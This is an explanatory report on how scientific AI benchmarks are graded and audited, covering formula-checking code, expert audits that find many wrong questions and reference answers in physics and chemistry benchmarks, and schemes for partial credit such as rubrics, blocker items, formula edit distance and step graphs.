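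About three quarters of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam require a short written answer, and the rest are multiple choice. Phan and colleagues use a model grader that accepts different formats, such as a fraction instead of a decimal. The grader handles differences in notation well enough, but the reference answer still has to be short and settled, so questions that experts disagree on are excluded.

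Chung and colleagues found a way to check formulas without a model grader. The model under test must write its answer as a short computer function. A program runs this function and the expert's on the same inputs and compares the outputs. One of their simpler problems asks for the angular frequency $\omega$ of a photon with initial energy $E$ after it bounces off an electron at an angle $\theta$. The answer is

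$$\omega=\frac{1}{\dfrac{\hbar}{E}+\dfrac{\hbar}{mc^2}(1-\cos\theta)}$$

where $m$ is the electron's mass, $c$ the speed of light and $\hbar$ the reduced Planck constant. The function takes all five quantities as inputs, so the model can arrange the formula however it likes and the units take care of themselves.

The choice of test inputs affects whether a check catches a wrong formula. Suppose a model leaves out the electron's recoil and answers $\omega=E/\hbar$. For visible light with an energy of 2 eV, this differs from the correct value by less than one part in 100,000 even if the photon bounces straight back, so almost any tolerance would accept the wrong answer. For a gamma ray of 511,000 eV that bounces straight back, the correct value is a third of the wrong one. Chung and colleagues therefore use several inputs from different ranges. A single set of values, as in many TheoPhysEval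 problems, can miss such a mistake unless it is well chosen.

They considered putting numbers in the questions, as Chandra and colleagues later did, but decided against it partly because the models would have to do arithmetic. The models they were testing in February 2025 were bad at long calculations. Arithmetic is less of a concern for agents that can write and run their own programs.

Code can't easily compare every kind of mathematical answer. Chung and colleagues excluded problems whose final answers contain derivatives, integrals or tensors (arrays of components that describe quantities such as the curvature of spacetime). The same tensor expression can take many forms because of its symmetries, and a spacetime has infinitely many correct formulas, one for each choice of coordinates. The exclusion is substantial because these objects are common in theoretical physics.

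When the answer is an object that is hard to check, the question writer can often ask for something simpler that depends on it. One TheoPhysEval problem requires working out the most general mathematical description of a particle made of four quarks, but the final answer is only the number of independent terms in that description. A program can easily check this number, though a correct count doesn't show that the terms themselves are right.

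### What checkable questions leave out

One objection to requiring checkable answers is that a test with this requirement favors calculation over deciding what to work on, weighing conflicting evidence and noticing when a question is badly posed. Scientists don't spend most of their time on questions with one short, known answer.

Chandra and colleagues largely agree. In their account, a theorist first constructs a theory, then asks a good question about it, then turns the question into a concrete calculation. There is an answer to verify only at that late stage. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier problem that is still interesting, and in their experience agents are poor at changing direction in this way. When asked to propose new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. They stress that they can't quantify these impressions,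 which come from their own work and conversations.

The requirements remove the need for judgment from their own problems. In a linked problem about a crystal, the contributor prescribes every setting of the calculation and tells the agent not to "substitute a value you consider better". This makes sense for grading, because a different reasonable choice would change the answer. But choosing the settings is part of a physicist's job in this kind of calculation.

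Still, a question can have a checkable answer without spelling out the method. The black-string problem is only two sentences long. The agent didn't choose the problem, but it has to work out what the terms mean, find or recall the relevant theory and decide how to solve the equations.

The curve-fitting problem comes closest to requiring an agent to weigh evidence, since the agent has to infer a law from data. No agent solved it, and it was also the one problem that Chandra and colleagues couldn't convert to numbers. This suggests that the easiest questions to grade may also be the ones that models are best at, but a single failure is weak evidence, especially as the stored solution stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation".

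Chandra and colleagues point out that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics but have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite their near-perfect score on these calculations. This fits the researchers' view that calculation is only part of the work, since an open problem in mathematics is usually already well posed. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for only about a month.

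## How often are the questions and reference answers themselves wrong?

Specialists who recheck well-known benchmarks tend to find many defects. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues reported an audit of 608 questions from six physics benchmarks. Their reviewers did not look at 252 of the questions, but still found a defect in the question or reference answer for 194, about a third of all 608.

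### An audit of six physics benchmarks

Most of the team were physicists at Yale. Faculty members advised on their own fields, and graduate students and other researchers did most of the reviewing. Three of the benchmarks reuse existing exercises and exams: UGPhysics (undergraduate problems), PHYBench (up to olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (more advanced problems). Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of condensed matter, such as solids) and CritPt.

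On four of the benchmarks, the team reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one at each in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. If the benchmark's own grader rejected every attempt, reviewers labeled the failure a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the team reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. It covered all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark but only 56 of the 70 in CritPt, because it lacked specialists for the rest.

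| Benchmark | Questions covered | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |

The paper adds these up to 308 errors: 194 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 19 model errors. According to its appendix, however, the pooled figures leave out CritPt and CMT-Benchmark because their audits worked differently. The other four alone have 143 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 12 model errors. Model errors make up about 6% of the first count and 5% of the second.

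Nearly all the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based graders. Every set had benchmark errors, but the expert-written sets had more than the recycled exercises. This may be because many students and teachers have already worked through a textbook problem, while perhaps only two or three people have ever solved a new research question.

Some of the errors are simple mistakes. A question in HLE-Physics describes the angles between four stars as two observers see them, and asks for the ratio $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the ratio can't be negative, but the stored answer is $-\sqrt{2}$. The writer had the right formula but got the final arithmetic wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered $2-\sqrt2$ and got no credit. In PRISM-Physics, a multiple-choice question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector without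 giving any distance, speed or timing. The model replied that the question didn't give enough information to tell, and the grader marked this wrong too.

### The Kitaev example

Unstated conventions are harder to spot than arithmetic errors. One CritPt challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes quantum spins (tiny magnets) on a honeycomb lattice. Each pair of neighboring spins contributes to the energy through a product of two spin components, multiplied by a coupling strength $J$. With $J$ set to 1 for every pair, the solver must find how many states share the lowest energy, how many of these belong to a certain class, and what the energy is to three decimal places.

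Physicists write the spin components in two ways. Some use Pauli matrices $\sigma$, whose possible values are $+1$ and $-1$. Others use spin operators $S=\sigma/2$, whose possible values are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. For any two neighbors $i$ and $j$,

$$S_iS_j=\frac{\sigma_i}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_j}{2}=\frac14\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

Every term in the energy is therefore four times smaller in the second convention, so two physicists working from the same wording could get $E$ and $E/4$. The two counts are the same in both conventions, because dividing every energy by four doesn't change which states are lowest. A solver could understand the model perfectly, get the first two parts right and still miss the third by a factor of four, which no sensible tolerance would cover. The reviewer fixed the challenge by writing out the energy formula in Pauli matrices.

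### What the corrections did to the scores

On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the team repaired defective questions and answers where possible. On the other four benchmarks, they simply dropped the questions with benchmark errors. They then tested the models again, using a model grader adapted from Humanity's Last Exam throughout. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Questions kept |
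|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 116 of 202 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 49 of 50 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 54 of 70 |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 87 of 100 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 74 of 100 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 82 of 100 |

All of these are mean@4 scores except the 32.3%, a mean@5 that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had published.

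The similar increases have quite different causes. On HLE-Physics, the original 47.3% is equivalent to full credit on about 95.5 of the 202 questions. If all that credit came from the 116 questions kept, dropping the other 86 would have raised the score to 82% without any new answers. So deletion can account for the whole increase, and the corrected score depends heavily on whether those 86 questions were defective.

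On PRISM-Physics, the same calculation gives at most 17.6%. Most of the increase to 94.6% must therefore come from the new grader. On CMT-Benchmark, the team kept the same grader and nearly all the questions, so the increase comes mainly from the 29 questions they repaired.

CritPt is the least clear case. Its official reference answers are private and outsiders get only an overall score, so the reviewers had to solve the challenges themselves and use their own answers as the reference. Against these answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges with their original wording. The choice of challenges can't explain the difference from the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis recorded, because the model would have scored only about 40% on those 56 even if they included all of its recorded successes.

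Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in evaluation, citing the faulty graders they found elsewhere. That is plausible but hard to confirm because the official answers are private. Those answers might be wrong, the official grader might reject correct responses, or the reviewers might have made some of the same mistakes as the model. Differences in how the two groups ran the model might also contribute.

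A separate audit offers some support. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and that Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. But Anthropic has an interest in its own model's score, and it used a different model, grader and set of corrections.

### How far to trust the audit

The audit's biggest gap is that on four benchmarks nobody reviewed the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer, so any undeserved credit stayed in the scores. Reviewers could therefore find reasons to raise the scores on these benchmarks but hardly any to lower them.

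For each failed answer on these four benchmarks, the reviewers, who were physics PhD students, also saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, along with the problem and reference answer. They were supposed to judge the question and reference answer first, but reading a fluent derivation and a second AI's opinion of it may make the reference answer seem less convincing. The procedure on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark was better in this respect, because reviewers were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. But only one reviewer handled each question there, and reviewers could use AI tools.

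On the four benchmarks, two people labeled 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56 (28.6%). A third review settled each disagreement. In 34 of the 56, the two reviewers disagreed over whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, and either way the model was right or the question unfair. The other 22 concerned whether the model was wrong. If all 22 had been settled against the model, at most 34 of the 250 failures would have been model errors, still under 14%. Random carelessness therefore can't explain the result, although a bias that both reviewers shared would not show up in these figures.

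Ansari and colleagues answer some of these objections in their discussion of limitations. They say that the model had solved many of the dropped questions correctly and the stored answers were wrong, so they weren't just removing questions that the model found hard. They accept that repairs involve judgment and that scores before and after may not be strictly comparable. They also argue that auditing the unreviewed CritPt challenges would probably still leave the score much higher than 32.3%. The arithmetic supports them if their own reference answers are right, because a model that failed all 16 challenges outside the corrected set would still get 67.5% on the original 70.

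The exact corrected scores are somewhat doubtful, especially on HLE-Physics. But the broader finding is hard to dispute, because any physicist can check many of the errors, some with only algebra.

Some genuine failures remain among the 462 questions kept. On 45 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. One question asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams. The model correctly found 48, 16 and 128 every time, but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In another, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model applied a rule about the center of mass to the places where the fragments land, although they can land at different times. Developers can learn from these failures, but they are hard to find when most apparent failures aren't the model's fault.

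### Why difficult benchmarks collect faulty questions

Many test makers try draft questions on existing models and keep only those the models fail. This *selection against models* makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because even a perfect model would fail them.

Suppose writers submit 100 drafts, 10 of which have a wrong reference answer, and a model can solve 80% of the sound ones. The model solves 72 of the 90 sound drafts and fails 18. It also "fails" all 10 faulty drafts, assuming that it never reproduces the writer's mistake. The benchmark keeps 28 questions, and 10 of them, about 36%, are faulty. In general, if a share $e$ of drafts are faulty and the model solves a share $s$ of the sound ones, the faulty share of the questions kept is

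$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-s)}$$

Filtering with a weak model barely raises the share of faulty questions, from 10% to 11% when $s$ is 10%. When $s$ is 95%, the share rises to 69%. Test makers who filter for questions that stump the best current models therefore need to check their questions much more carefully than those who don't filter.

Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter. According to Phan and colleagues, writers made about 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and around 13,000 succeeded. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer that the models didn't give, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the successes. Human reviewers then had to catch such errors in questions meant to stump specialists, but their instructions didn't require them to check a writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

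The same arithmetic applies to an audit that looks only at failures. A better model fails fewer sound questions, so a larger share of its failures come from faults in the benchmark. The finding that only about 5% of failures were the model's fault therefore partly reflects the strength of GPT-5.6 Sol. A weaker model would have made many more errors of its own on the same questions.

### Three estimates for Humanity's Last Exam

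In July 2025, before the physics audit, FutureHouse, a lab that builds AI for science, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. The lab used human review and AI analysis to compare the benchmark's answers with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of incorrect or misleading answers at about 29%. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

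Phan and colleagues responded with their own expert review, which found lower rates of disagreement with the stored answers: 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to make a question disputed, so part of the argument is over how many experts must object before a question counts as bad. Some disputed answers may also be correct, since the dissenting expert may be wrong. The benchmark's makers also set up HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep revising.

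Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, while several models made eight attempts at each question as a cross-check. In-house experts made the final decision and approved 668 questions unchanged. Two outside teams independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and the in-house experts settled on final versions of 1,143. They classified the remaining 689 as uncertain.

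More than 668 questions were usable, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Accuracy gains can be used to estimate how many revisions changed the question or the stored answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on the questions with such changes and by 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If the other questions contributed nothing to the increase, those with such changes make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models with published results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About a quarter of the text-only questions thus seem to have needed a change that could affect the score, which is close to FutureHouse's figure for biology and chemistry.

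Zhai and colleagues sorted the defects into 19 types: five for questions, four for answers and ten for worked solutions. Most defective answers were incorrect, from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. One medical answer placed the damage that caused an eye nerve's paralysis in the wrong part of the brainstem. Incomplete, vague or badly formatted answers were less common. The defects in the questions varied more by subject. In computer science, 95% were errors of notation or formatting that changed the meaning. In physics, the most common type was an ambiguous or contradictory statement, which is consistent with the problem with conventions in the Kitaev example.

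On the full text-only set, corrections raised the seven models' scores by about 8 to 12 points. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% to 48.2%, GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%. The models' order did not change, so the original scores were good enough to rank them but understated how much they could do.

Before the corrections, the models scored between 8% and 20% on the questions that were later changed. Some of the changes may have been too small to affect a grade, but these scores suggest that models sometimes get credit on defective questions, which an audit of failures misses.

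The repairs may be biased, because the team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested, and because models helped propose the repairs after seeing earlier models' responses. In-house experts made the final decisions, but if they leaned toward what the models agreed on, the new reference answers would favor models in general. To the study's credit, the team left more than a quarter of the benchmark unresolved instead of forcing a decision on doubtful cases.

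The estimates for Humanity's Last Exam run from 15% to about 30%, and the 86 defective questions in HLE-Physics make up 43% of that part of the test. These figures cover different subjects and use different definitions of a defect. A reviewer who counts every missing convention will find far more defects than one who looks only for wrong answers. Even the lowest figure is high enough to affect comparisons between top-scoring models, whose scores differ by a few points.

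### Scientific code

Benchmarks that run a model's code can have faulty reference values too. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audits one such benchmark, SciCode. Its problems come from real research, and each is split into subproblems that build on one another. A model solves a main problem only if its code passes the tests for every subproblem, so one bad test can make it fail the whole problem.

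Scores on SciCode had stopped rising in 2026, with the strongest models all solving around 60% of subproblems. A team checked all 65 main problems in the test set and found 263 defects. They dropped one problem, about focusing a laser beam, because its description didn't determine a unique answer. Of the defects, 192 caused correct programs to fail, and these affected 58 of the remaining 64 main problems.

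The most common scientific defect was an unspecified convention, with 77 cases. Another 33 were wrong reference values, including one caused by a sign error in a formula. One test required agreement to about one part in $10^{15}$, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can reliably achieve. Another, for a random simulation of a helium atom, passed only programs that drew random numbers in a particular order. The corrected test checks that the average energy is close enough to the known value. Finding 150 of the 192 defects required specialist knowledge of the relevant physics or mathematics.

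After the corrections, the 12 models tested solved 84–98% of subproblems, up from 45–60%, and 69–92% of main problems, up from 9–27%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 23.4% of main problems to 92.2%. Seed 2.1 Pro, which had solved the most main problems on the original version, came sixth on the corrected one, although its original lead was only one problem and most scores come from a single run.

Hu and colleagues checked every problem for tests that were too lenient or too strict, regardless of what any model had answered. They found eight lenient tests, compared with the 192 defects that rejected correct programs. In this benchmark at least, checking only the programs that failed would therefore have missed few of the errors.

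The corrections may have given hints. Spelling out a convention does help a model, but only with something it couldn't have worked out from the original description. For the four models the team examined in detail, all 164 newly passed subproblems traced back to a documented correction. However, the team did all the reviewing itself, so no outsider has confirmed in a blind review that the problems are as hard as before.

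### Finding errors without rechecking everything

Careful audits take a lot of expert time, and few benchmarks will get one. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs*, propose using models' past responses to decide which questions experts should look at first. Their method relies on an assumption behind most leaderboards that one average score adequately describes a model's ability. If that holds, stronger models should do better than weaker ones on each question, and a question with the opposite pattern is suspect. Experts still have to decide whether a suspect question is flawed, because a sound question can also produce an unusual pattern if one model happens to know its topic well.

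Models' stated confidence may also help to identify defective questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired defective question statements, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points. That difference is probably too small to identify a bad question by itself, but it could help reviewers decide which questions to check first.

Both clues are weakest in question sets that were filtered most strictly to remove questions models could answer. If every model fails a question, no one can tell from the pattern of right and wrong answers whether the question is very hard or the reference answer is wrong, so someone has to solve it again.

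## How is partial credit given to a long scientific answer?

The audits above mostly concern answers that are either right or wrong. A long answer can be right in some parts and wrong in others, and the test maker has to decide what each part is worth. Suppose a model correctly sets the stone's lost potential energy equal to its kinetic energy, $mgh=\frac12mv^2$, but then drops the factor of 2 and answers $v=\sqrt{gh}$, or 14 m/s. Answer matching gives it nothing. Four other schemes would give it something:

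- *A rubric.* The writer lists criteria with points, say 4 for the energy equation, 3 for solving it correctly and 3 for the value 19.8 m/s. The grader checks them one at a time, and the response gets 4 out of 10.
- *Credit per subtask.* The writer asks first for the energy lost per kilogram and then for the speed. The model gets the first part right (196 joules) and the second wrong, so it earns half the credit.
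- *Distance between expressions.* A program counts the changes needed to turn one formula into the other and converts the count into a score. Under the version described below, $\sqrt{gh}$ gets about 43 out of 100.
- *An overall mark.* The grader reads the whole response and picks one number from 0 to 10. One grader might give it 7 because the physics is right, and another 3 because the answer is wrong.

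An overall mark can reward a good approach that nobody anticipated, but it doesn't show where a response lost credit, and graders may not use the whole scale. When Yeadon and colleagues piloted their study of physics solutions, they asked annotators to judge how coherent each solution was, but dropped the question because about 92% of the 103 judgments were the same. One remedy is to define each mark in words. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) does this with a three-point scale, describing what earns 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion.

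### Average points or a pass mark

FrontierScience's research track has 60 published questions, split equally among physics, chemistry and biology. Each should take a researcher at least three to five hours. The question's writer supplies a solution and a rubric of pass/fail items worth 10 points in total. An item might require a particular equation. At least two other experts review the solution and rubric. GPT-5 then marks the responses, and Wang and colleagues count 7 points or more as a success.

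The best models' score of 25% at release is therefore the share of successes, not the share of points. Scores have since risen. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3%, and Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* ranked Seed-2.0-Pro first in May 2026, at 33.4%. Neither leaderboard includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the current best score is probably higher. Wang and colleagues discarded or reworked drafts on which OpenAI's internal models scored well, so comparisons with the company's models need some care.

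Wang and colleagues note that testers could also use average points or a different pass mark. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this made-up example with two models and five questions:

| Model | Points on each question | Average | Success at 7 points | Success at 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 0, 0 | 42% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Someone who needs finished answers might prefer A, which answers three questions to the required standard, while a scientist who plans to correct a draft anyway might prefer B. B's score of zero depends on the choice of pass mark, and lowering that mark by one point puts B well ahead.

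Liu, Ho and colleagues report both kinds of score in *LifeSciBench*, a benchmark also from OpenAI. It has 750 life-science tasks with 19,020 rubric criteria, and a response passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

| Model | Average share of points | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
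| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

Models rank in the same order by points and by tasks passed, but the size of the lead differs. GPT-Rosalind, a model specialized for the life sciences, earned 11% more points than GPT-5.5 and passed 40% more tasks. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model may miss a required constraint, use the wrong evidence or leave a calculation incomplete.

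### A rubric in full

One LifeSciBench task concerns PILRA, a protein on immune cells. People with a certain PILRA variant have a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, which suggests that a drug blocking the protein might help. Researchers put human microglia, the brain's immune cells, into mice with a weakened immune system and Alzheimer's-like plaques. An antibody that blocks PILRA reproduced the benefits of removing the PILRA gene from the microglia, including less brain inflammation. The AI must judge whether this is enough proof of concept in a living animal to support the antibody as a treatment, and identify the main limitations of the mouse model.

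The rubric has 11 items worth 72 points:

| What the response should point out | Points |
|---|---|
| The mice lack normal immune cells outside the brain | 5 |
| The model doesn't fully reproduce inflammation in Alzheimer's disease | 5 |
| It favors effects on microglia | 9 |
| It reproduces interactions between neurons and microglia incompletely | 8 |
| It ignores PILRA's role in restraining inflammation outside the brain | 9 |
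| It misses how PILRA limits the spread and activity of several immune cell types | 4 |
| It misses PILRA's effect on T cells | 4 |
| It can't show whether a dose exists that is both safe and effective | 9 |
| It can't show how much antibody gets used up before reaching the brain | 9 |
| It misses that PILRA has opposite effects inside and outside the brain | 5 |
| The model is not sufficient proof of concept | 5 |

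Liu and colleagues asked their writers to make each item specific, limit it to one claim, and avoid double counting unless the items cover distinct aspects of an answer. This makes grading easier because the grader makes 11 small decisions instead of one big one. But the items are less independent than they look, since five of them, worth 27 points, follow largely from the observation that the mice lack a normal immune system outside the brain. A response that starts from this observation can earn many of these points, but a response that misses it may lose them all.

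The weights are also odd, because the task asks a yes-or-no question but the correct answer, "no", is worth only 5 of the 72 points. A response that lists every limitation and still concludes that the evidence is sufficient would get 67 points, or 93%, and pass. A response with the right conclusion and only half of the other points would fail. The rubric mostly rewards thorough criticism, which is valuable, but a company deciding whether to fund the drug would probably care more about the conclusion.

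### Requirements that other points can't outweigh

FrontierPhysics (You et al.) makes some requirements compulsory. Agents get a research problem and must produce numerical results and a scientific paper. A program checks the results, and a model grader checks the paper against a rubric. Some rubric items are *blockers*, which the paper must satisfy to be scientifically valid. If the results fail the check or the paper doesn't satisfy every blocker, the score is zero.

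Otherwise, the score depends on the remaining criteria. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$ from 1 to 10 and the paper earns $s_i$ from 0 to 2 on it, the score is

$$100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

If two criteria have weights of 10 and 5, a paper that fully meets the first and partly meets the second gets 25 out of 30, or 83%. If it also has a wrong numerical result, it gets zero, however well written it is. The response that got 93% in the PILRA task would also get zero if the conclusion were made a blocker.

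You et al. tested 22 models in 26 configurations on 56 tasks, three times each. No configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. Blockers make a pass easier to interpret, but they also make mistakes in the test more harmful. A badly worded item worth 5 of 72 points can change a score by at most 5 points, while a badly worded blocker can wrongly fail the whole response.

### Dividing the work into subtasks

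*PRL-Bench* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 papers from *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks, each with several subtasks, such as a derivation or a numerical calculation. Each subtask has a reference answer and a rubric for the intermediate steps, both with points fixed in advance. GPT-5 awards the points, and the team adds them up and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's score is the average of five runs.

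The subtasks are mostly independent so that an early mistake doesn't carry over into later ones. On TheoPhysEval, by contrast, GLM-5.3 lost credit on four linked problems because of one sign error. The drawback is that real research does have linked steps, where an early mistake can ruin the result.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score in April 2026, at 44.27 points. This average isn't comparable with the 25% success rate on FrontierScience. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both averaged about 37.4 points, but about 47% of GPT-5.4's errors were wrong concepts or formulas, while 64% of Claude's were incomplete or unsupported answers. A developer would need to fix different things in the two models, which their total scores don't show.

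### Measuring the distance between formulas

*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for a wrong formula without looking at the steps that led to it. Its program first simplifies the response and the reference answer and checks whether they are equal. If they are not, it represents each formula as a tree whose nodes are numbers, variables and operations. For example, the tree for $\sqrt{2gh}$ can have six nodes: 2, $g$, $h$, the product that joins them, the power and its exponent of ½.

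The program then finds the smallest number of nodes to insert, delete or replace to turn one tree into the other. If $r$ is this number divided by the number of nodes in the reference tree, the score is

$$\begin{cases}100 & \text{if } r=0\\ 60-100r & \text{if } 0<r<0.6\\ 0 & \text{if } r\ge 0.6\end{cases}$$

Turning $\sqrt{2gh}$ into $\sqrt{gh}$ means deleting one node out of six, which gives a score of 43. Deleting or inserting a whole branch of more than five nodes counts as fewer edits than the branch has nodes (8 edits for a branch of 10, for instance), because a branch often represents one physical effect, such as one contribution to an electric potential.

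The method can give a nonsensical answer as much credit as one with a small slip. Replacing the height $h$ with a time $t$ also takes one edit, so $\sqrt{2gt}$ gets 43 too, although it doesn't have the units of a speed. The score also depends on how the software writes the formula. If it splits the root into $\sqrt2\sqrt g\sqrt h$, the reference tree has ten nodes. The forgotten $\sqrt2$ then accounts for three of them, which lowers that answer's score to 30, while the score for $\sqrt{2gt}$ rises to 50. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores units and suggest adding a check for them.

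None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol got a score of zero for $P/(3\sqrt6)$, which equals the reference answer $\sqrt6P/18$ and so should have a distance of zero. The cause is probably another rule, which gives a score of zero if anything goes wrong while the program is reading, converting or comparing the formulas. Qiu and colleagues blame such failures on the model for using the wrong format, but a failure alone doesn't show whether the model or the program is at fault. Partial credit doesn't help here because the program never gets as far as comparing the trees.

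Qiu and colleagues report that 500 questions graded with their distance score are about as informative as 1,500 marked right or wrong. This is true if uncertainty is measured relative to each model's score, but partial credit lowers this ratio partly by raising the scores. The benefit can be much smaller when comparing two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro led DeepSeek-R1 by 11.8 points on accuracy and 11.6 on the distance score, and the standard error of the difference fell only from about 2.6 to 2.3. That is equivalent to adding about a fifth more questions. Some other pairs gain more, but o3 and o4-mini are slightly harder to tell apart with partial credit.

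*CMPhysBench* (2025) extends the method to equations, intervals, matrices and sets of several values, which allows more kinds of questions. The score still measures how similar two answers look when written out.

### Scoring the steps as a graph

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, score the formulas in a solution, not just the last one. They represent the reference solution as a graph in which arrows connect each formula to those derived from it. For the stone, it might have four formulas:

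1. The potential energy lost is $mgh$.
2. The kinetic energy gained is $\frac12mv^2$.
3. These are equal, so $mgh=\frac12mv^2$.
4. Therefore $v=\sqrt{2gh}$.

The third formula depends on the first two, and the fourth depends on the third. A program looks for each formula in the response, allowing for algebraic rearrangement. Whenever it finds one, it also gives credit for everything that the formula depends on. If $M$ is the set of formulas found, $\mathrm{Anc}(M)$ the set of their prerequisites and $F$ the set of all formulas in the graph, the score is

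$$\frac{|M\cup \mathrm{Anc}(M)|}{|F|}$$

The response that ends in 14 m/s contains the third formula, so it also gets credit for the first two and scores 75%. A response containing only $v=\sqrt{2gh}$ gets 100%, because the program counts the other steps as completed. Without this rule, a model would lose points for skipping obvious algebra.

Zhao and colleagues prove that their scoring rule is optimal, but they assume that a formula justifies credit for all its prerequisites. If it does, and nothing else earns credit, theirs is the only possible rule. The proof can't show that a model which wrote the last formula understood the earlier ones.

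Step scores are much higher than final-answer scores. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting got 54% for steps and 29% for final answers. Some models also change rank. GPT-4o mini scored below Qwen3-235B on final answers (10.1% against 11.9%) but above it on steps (27.1% against 21.5%). All these scores are probably too low, because PRISM-Physics relies on the kind of rule-based matching that caused many of the grader errors in Ansari and colleagues' audit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with answers in words, some mathematical notation, and expressions that are equal only in the context of the problem.

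Giving credit for steps can limit how much a flawed question lowers a model's score. One PRISM-Physics problem asks for the maximum $n$ at which a circular orbit is stable under a force proportional to $1/r^n$. The model correctly derived $n<3$ and then gave 3 as the maximum. Zhao and colleagues present this as a model error, since the orbit isn't stable at exactly 3. The question is also flawed, because there is no largest value below 3 unless $n$ has to be a whole number. Grading only the final answer would give the model no credit for an otherwise sound derivation.

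### Reasoning or resemblance?

Another common way to solve the stone problem is to find the fall time, $t=\sqrt{2h/g}$, and then the landing speed, $v=gt$. Suppose a model takes this route, forgets the same factor of 2 and also answers 14 m/s. It scores 0% because none of its formulas appear in the graph above. The model that used energy made an equally good attempt with the same mistake, but it got 75% only because it followed the author's route more closely.

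PRISM-Physics gives a correct final formula credit for the steps leading to it, so using a different method from the reference solution mostly lowers the scores of wrong answers. A rubric gives no such credit unless its writer provides for it. If 4 of the 10 points are for intermediate equations, a response that reaches the right answer by another method can score 6 and fail. Qiu and colleagues chose to score only final formulas partly because physics problems often have several valid solutions.

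You et al. check each task before adding it to FrontierPhysics. Contributors run at least three agents on the task, and a reviewer reads the attempts to look for valid work that the test would reject. The reviewers also want rubrics to contain insights that only someone who had done the research would have. This makes the test harder to pass with general knowledge, but it increases the risk of rewarding the original researcher's habits.

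Comparing step scores with human marks gives some idea of how well they work. Zhao and colleagues had two experts mark a model's solutions to 70 problems, and brought in a third when the two disagreed widely. They measured how well automatic scores matched the experts' marks using *Kendall's tau-b*, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the solutions identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The graph method did somewhat better, at 0.346, than a language model that marked each solution simply right or wrong, at 0.294. Ignoring ties, 0.346 means that the graph method and the experts ordered only about two thirds of the pairs of solutions the same way, when chance alone would give half.

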